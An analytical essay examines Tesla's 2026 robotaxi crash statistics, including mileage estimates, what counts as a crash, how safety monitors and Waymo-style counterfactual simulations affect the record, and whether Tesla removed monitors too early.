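In February 2026, news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing once every 57,000 miles, about four times as often as human drivers. Electrek calculated that figure (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*) by dividing an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes reported at that point. Gioino attributes the human benchmark, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, to Tesla's own safety report.

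The mileage is the first weak point, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Electrek, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), therefore extrapolated to mid-January from about 700,000 paid miles through November in Tesla's earnings data. A month earlier, Electrek had read the total through November as about 500,000.

The miles in this calculation were paid miles, but seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car, when presumably nobody was paying. If the mileage total leaves out empty driving, the calculation counts those seven crashes but not the miles driven on those trips. Between five and seven of the crashes happened with a passenger aboard (two narratives are unclear), or one every 114,000 to 160,000 paid miles. That is still worse than the human benchmark, but by a factor of two or less rather than four.

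The word "crash" also covers different things on each side of the comparison. Few people would tell anyone about a tyre touching a kerb at 2 mph, but Tesla has to report it if it causes damage. Gioino also compares the robotaxis with a national average of one crash every 500,000 miles and concludes that they crashed about eight times as often. This second comparison is even weaker if, as seems likely, the average comes from police-reported crashes.

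IIHS measured how much this matters for Level 4 cars in general. It excluded a quarter of the records it examined because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or no crash had taken place. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be milder than those people typically report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, only about three of its 14 crashes would count. That would be about one every 260,000 miles, a rate roughly twice the national average. Three crashes are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result depends heavily on how a crash is defined.

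Tesla's supporters also point out that other drivers caused many of the crashes. This matters when judging the software, but the human averages also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so the comparison should count such crashes for both Tesla and human drivers or for neither.

The robotaxis drove in a city, where there is more to hit per mile than on a motorway, while the human averages cover all kinds of road. That may explain some of the difference, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the rest. With 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between one every 34,000 miles and one every 105,000, and even the better figure is well short of 229,000.

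The robotaxis appear to have had a lot of minor contacts for the distance they drove. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they were four times worse than human drivers, nor would it support a claim that they were as safe. Tesla could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its monitored mileage, including empty trips. Tesla's October 2026 safety report leaves out miles driven with a monitor, according to AutoGuide.

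Comparing crash counts without mileage is even less reliable. By spring 2026, Waymo had reported 60 incidents in Austin since June 2025 and Tesla had reported 15, according to Audacy. But Waymo had 200 cars there and Tesla had fewer than 40, so the totals alone are little help in judging which company's cars were safer.

### The crashes that monitors prevented

In its January headline, Electrek stressed that the robotaxis had crashed more often than people "even with monitor". The reasoning is sound, because if monitors prevented any crashes, the software alone would have had a worse record. The reports cannot show how much worse, because the order requires a report only when there is an impact, which excludes any crash a monitor prevented.

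The best-known interventions are missing from Tesla's reports because they ended without contact. They include the UPS truck that backed towards a robotaxi, the near miss in a car park and the train that a robotaxi apparently failed to detect. The public knows about them only because passengers or bystanders filmed them or posted about their rides.

Suppose two fleets each drive 500,000 miles. In the first, the software makes 20 mistakes that would each cause a crash, and the monitors prevent 15 of those crashes. In the second, the software makes five such mistakes, and the monitors miss them all. Both companies report five crashes, so their records look the same. If both then removed their monitors and nothing else changed, the first fleet would crash four times as often as the second.

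Even for the crashes that happened, the reports contain little information about what the monitors were doing. None of the 17 narratives mentions a stop command. A monitor may have pressed the button too late, decided against pressing it, or never noticed the hazard. Each problem would need a different remedy, such as a faster control, clearer instructions or shorter shifts.

The monitors' interventions may partly explain the pattern in the seven contacts. Five involved a mirror, a rear tyre or the rear of the car, which are hard to watch from the passenger seat. The software may be worst at judging those parts of the car. But the same pattern would appear if it also made many mistakes straight ahead and the monitors caught them. The crash reports fit both explanations, which have very different implications for a car with nobody in the front seat.

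Comparing cars with and without a safety operator does not isolate the operator's effect, because companies use them for different work. Slides by NHTSA (2026) compare crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car at an angle or from the side. In these crashes, about 24% of the cars without a safety driver were picking up passengers, but none of those with one were. A difference in crash rates between the groups could therefore come from the stops at the kerb rather than the safety driver.

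A useful record would list every stop command, with the speed, the reason and a simulation of what the car would have done without it. Volvo ran similar simulations after the Tempe crash. Such simulations depend on assumptions about how other people would have moved, so outsiders would need to check them, but they could help show whether a stop prevented a crash. IIHS has asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage and to separate remote driving from remote assistance in the operator field. Both changes would help, but neither would record a monitor's successful stop.

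## Deciding when the monitor can leave

Before a company removes the monitor, it needs to know how the car drives alone. Miles driven with a monitor aboard are only indirect evidence of this, because they show how the car and the monitor perform together.

### Simulating the trip without the intervention

The usual remedy is to log every intervention and use counterfactual simulation to work out what the car would have done without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo does this.

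When an operator takes over, Waymo loads the sensor recordings and the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment into a simulator. The simulator runs the software version that was in the car, and the simulated car drives on for a few seconds as if the operator had not taken over. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car occupies the same space as a recorded vehicle or person.

An overlap in the simulation doesn't prove that there would have been a crash, because other people would have reacted to what the car did. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and drives on. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind runs into it because its recorded driver had no reason to brake. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded driver with a model of how people brake or swerve after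 a delay. If the vehicles still touch, Waymo estimates how badly people would have been hurt.

In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with an operator at the wheel and had 19 actual contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Simulations of what would have happened if the operators hadn't intervened added 27 contacts. The cars had one contact every 321,000 miles with the operators, and would have had one every 133,000 miles without them. Counting only the actual contacts would have made the software look more than twice as good as it was.

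In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car did not touch anything. Intervention counts, like those California has collected from companies testing there, are therefore a poor guide to safety, because they combine a few prevented crashes with many harmless takeovers.

The simulations also suggest how much a stop button would have helped. Five of the simulated crashes were bad enough to set off an airbag, and in all five the software was already braking. In one, a driver came the wrong way down the lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped completely, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. A stop command would have helped in these cases only if the monitor had seen the danger before the software did. It would have been more useful in four milder cases, in which a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right.

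Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive. Their model gives one fixed response to each situation, whereas a real driver might be slower and crash. Waymo also owns the model, so outsiders cannot easily rerun the cases. To its credit, Waymo simulated the 2019 software rather than the latest version, which its engineers had already improved using those same takeovers.

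In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo says that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide that a car is ready.

Tesla could apply the method to stop commands, since its cars record their surroundings. It may be doing so privately, but it has published no results. Tesla would have an advantage because a monitor can change a car's behaviour much less than a safety driver can, so a monitored car's record should be closer to what the car would have done alone.

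### How Tesla removed its monitors

In December 2025, Tesla began testing cars in Austin with nobody in the front seats. Public rides without an employee in the car began on 22 January 2026, seven months after the service opened.

After Musk announced rides with no safety monitor in the car, Joe Tegtmeyer, whose monitor had stopped his robotaxi for a train the previous summer, filmed cars following his ride. The Drive considers Musk's claim literally true, but staff were still nearby in the following cars. Webtekno's *Tesla'dan Otonom Sürüşte Yeni Eşik* reports that Tesla later withdrew those cars too and kept remote control for when it was needed.

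The Drive connects the change to a new feature in Tesla's driving software. After certain errors, earlier versions prompted the driver to take over immediately, then shut down. The newer version keeps trying to recover by itself, as a car must when nobody is at the wheel. Alex Roy, who had just crossed the United States in a Tesla without intervening, saw the feature work twice. Two recoveries are not much evidence, and the feature does not help with errors the software fails to detect.

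For several months, Tesla ran cars both with and without monitors. In spring 2026 most of the Austin cars still carried a monitor, and Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* (2026) described the driverless fleet as small but expanding. Driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles in six cities by 22 July. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that they had passed one million miles by 3 September, after Tesla removed monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

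By 25 October, the Texas register listed 970 Tesla robotaxis, 463 of them Cybercabs, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The Bay Area cars still had an employee at the wheel.

Tesla could still put a monitor back in either model, but a safety driver only in the Model Y.

### Waymo's year in Austin

The supervised stages in Austin were about equally long, six months for Waymo and seven for Tesla. Waymo then tested for another six months with nobody at the wheel before it opened to the public, while Tesla went from its first tests with empty front seats to public rides within weeks.

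Waymo also arrived with much more experience. It had run driverless cars around Phoenix for years, and in early 2020 at least 90% of its rides there still had an operator aboard. Austin was Tesla's first robotaxi city. By mid-January 2026, Tesla's cars there had covered perhaps 800,000 miles, about what Waymo's Phoenix fleet drove with operators in seven weeks of 2019.

Tesla's customers have driven more than 16 billion kilometres with Full Self-Driving, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news report. Tesla has surely learned a lot about rare situations from this driving. But a customer sits at the wheel and can take over at any time, so the crash record again depends partly on the human.

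Waymo now reports 21 million driverless miles in Austin, about ten times Tesla's total there.

### How many miles a clean record needs

Once a car drives without a monitor, its safety record reflects how the car performs with whatever remote help it gets. But serious crashes are rare, so a short record without one may only be luck.

If events happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is

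chance of no events = e^(−rN)

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy told investors that Tesla had had "zero notable incidents" in its 380,000 driverless miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* (2026) calculates how likely average human drivers would be to cover that distance without an injury crash. It uses a benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, from a study in which Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared their driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and their chance of having none would be e^(−1.06), or about 35%.

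The claim also depended heavily on the word "notable". Elluswamy added that any reported incidents were cases of others hitting stationary robotaxis. But in May a remote driver had run a robotaxi, probably empty, into a tree stump in Houston. That crash doesn't fit his description, though he may have left it out because the software was not driving.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the true rate after a clean record. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a car whose true rate is above 3/N has less than a 5% chance of driving N miles without an event. To show with 95% confidence that its cars injure people less often than the benchmark of once every 360,000 miles, Tesla needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury. It reached that distance in September and had 3.11 million miles by 18 October. With no injuries in that distance, the upper bound is one every 1.04 million miles, just over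 a third of the benchmark rate.

Tesla's own estimates of what human drivers would have done over the 3.11 million miles allow the same calculation for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Chance that they would have had none |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | About 6 in 10 |

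Tesla's claim that its cars have hit no pedestrians or cyclists provides almost no statistical evidence of safety yet, although it is the claim most likely to reassure people on the street. Tesla would need about 18 million miles without such a collision to show that its cars do better than human drivers.

Deaths are rarer still. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

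These calculations assume that the software and the roads stayed the same, but both changed. About two-thirds of the 3.11 million miles came after 3 September, so the total mostly reflects recent software. Live in the Future cites a Reuters report that Tesla kept to quieter neighbourhoods away from the centre in several new cities. In early September, the service also closed at 10 p.m. Human drivers would probably crash less often under those conditions too.

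Tesla had almost none of this evidence when it decided to remove the monitors in January. A company can't collect driverless miles before it has driverless cars, so the first removal has to rely on monitored miles, simulations and judgement.

### Tesla's safety report of October 2026

Tesla's *Robotaxi Safety Report* covers 22 January to 18 October 2026 and includes only miles with no safety employee aboard. That is the right choice for measuring the car alone, but it means the report cannot show whether the crash rate changed when the monitors left. Miles with employees in a following car presumably count as driverless, because those employees were not aboard.

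Tesla's headline figures are no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Some news outlets claimed more. *5 млн км без единой аварии* claims five million kilometres without a single accident in its headline, but the article mentions only the absence of serious ones. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) uses Tesla's filings with NHTSA to count 24 driverless crashes by the end of September, in addition to 19 with monitors aboard.

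Figures from Motorhead, a blog critical of Tesla, suggest that the driverless cars' crash rate has fallen, although the blog argues that the robotaxis' crashes have risen faster than their mileage. The driverless cars had nine crashes in about half a million miles before August, or about one every 55,000 miles, and 15 in roughly 1.5 million miles in August and September, or about one every 100,000. Late reports could change this comparison.

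Newspaper crash totals can also combine different stages of testing and service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) mentions eight crashes alongside the two months since the driverless Cybercab service opened, but at least four of the crashes involved test cars with a driver at the wheel.

Tesla's methodology includes crashes in which a remote operator was helping or driving the car, rather than attributing them to the operator. But it counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes a case that this rule excludes, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. Someone in one of the other vehicles went to hospital.

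Leaving out that crash seems fair if Tesla also left similar crashes out of the human figure, but it may not have. Its estimate of 9.1 injury collisions for human drivers works out at one every 342,000 miles. That is close to the benchmark of one every 360,000, which includes vehicles that somebody else hit. If Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars made first contact with all human injury crashes, halving the human figure would roughly correct for that. Human drivers would then have had about a 1 in 100 chance of a clean record, so luck would still be an unlikely explanation.

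Waymo avoids this problem by counting crashes regardless of who was at fault, for its own cars and for human drivers.

Police data can distort the comparison in the other direction, making people look safer than they are, because it misses unreported crashes. In notes on its customer-car statistics, Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. The age of the cars favours Tesla, because the average American car is much older than a 2026 Model Y and protects its occupants less well. Researchers raised this objection to Tesla's customer-car statistics in Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, and it may apply here too.

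A crash count also misses dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) reports that the petitioner supplied three videos and that the agency had no crashes or injuries on file for the problem. A monitor in the car could have reported the speeding.

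### The Dallas pothole

One crash report is hard to reconcile with Tesla's claim of no injuries. In September 2026, a Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph. One rider later "alleged they sought medical care", according to the narrative in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The Machine Record, which takes the case from NHTSA's data, lists it as a minor injury with hospitalization.

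The crash happened during the period covered by Tesla's safety report. There was probably no monitor in the car, because Tesla usually mentions a monitor in its narratives when one was aboard, and this narrative includes only two riders. Motorhead also counts one crash with a hospital visit among the driverless ones. That may be this crash or the one with the SUV at the stop sign.

The first-contact rule does not obviously exclude the case, since the robotaxi drove into the pothole itself. Tesla may not count hitting a pothole as a collision for this purpose, although it filed a crash report. It may also require a confirmed injury, and a rider's statement that they sought care does not prove they were hurt. Or the complaint may have reached Tesla too late for the report.

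The register's link to NHTSA has the number of a different report, so the details could contain an error, but the speed matches the highest in Electrek's analysis of the 43 robotaxi crashes.

Counting the Dallas case as one injury in 3.11 million miles would weaken the 95% bound from one injury every 1.04 million miles to one every 660,000. Also counting the person hospitalized in the stop-sign crash would weaken it to one every 490,000, which is still better than the human benchmark of one every 360,000. So the Dallas case doesn't overturn Tesla's broader claim, but Tesla should explain why its count is still zero.

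### Whether Tesla removed them too early

The case for removing monitors early is that they can do little to prevent crashes and may get hurt. A stop command had a realistic chance of preventing only four of the 17 crashes up to March 2026, and the only two people injured in those crashes were monitors. Without a monitor, a robotaxi driving to its next pick-up has nobody in it to be injured.

Even a well-equipped operator may add little once the software is good. Waymo's figures show that its operators prevented one contact every 226,000 miles. At 15 mph and eight hours a day, an operator would work for about seven and a half years between prevented contacts, most of which would have hurt nobody. A monitor with only a stop button would prevent fewer and would find it very hard to stay alert for so long.

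But Tesla's software may have been far below that level. Its monitors stopped two possible accidents in the first three days, when the cars had probably covered about 1,500 miles. That was early in the trial, and nobody has simulated what would have happened without the monitors. Even if the software had become a hundred times better by January 2026, though, the monitors would have been preventing an accident every 75,000 miles, three times as often as Waymo's operators in 2019.

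People outside the car matter too. Unlike a rider, a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi cannot decline one that has no monitor, and a stop command protects that pedestrian more than anyone else.

Tesla limited the danger by removing its monitors gradually. In the first six months, the driverless cars covered only 380,000 miles. Average human drivers would have had about one injury crash over that distance. Even if the software had been several times worse than human drivers, it would probably have injured only a handful of people before Tesla could react. The cautious pace is a reasonable defence of the January decision, but the secrecy is much harder to defend because nobody outside the company could check whether the monitors were still useful.

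Tesla will face the decision again whenever it changes the software substantially. Teslarati reports that version 15 of Full Self-Driving has roughly ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) as earlier versions. Tesla plans to use it to run the service around the clock. The 3.11 million miles are weaker evidence for software that has changed this much. Tesla could put monitors back in some of the Model Ys for the first few weeks, log every stop command and publish the simulation results.
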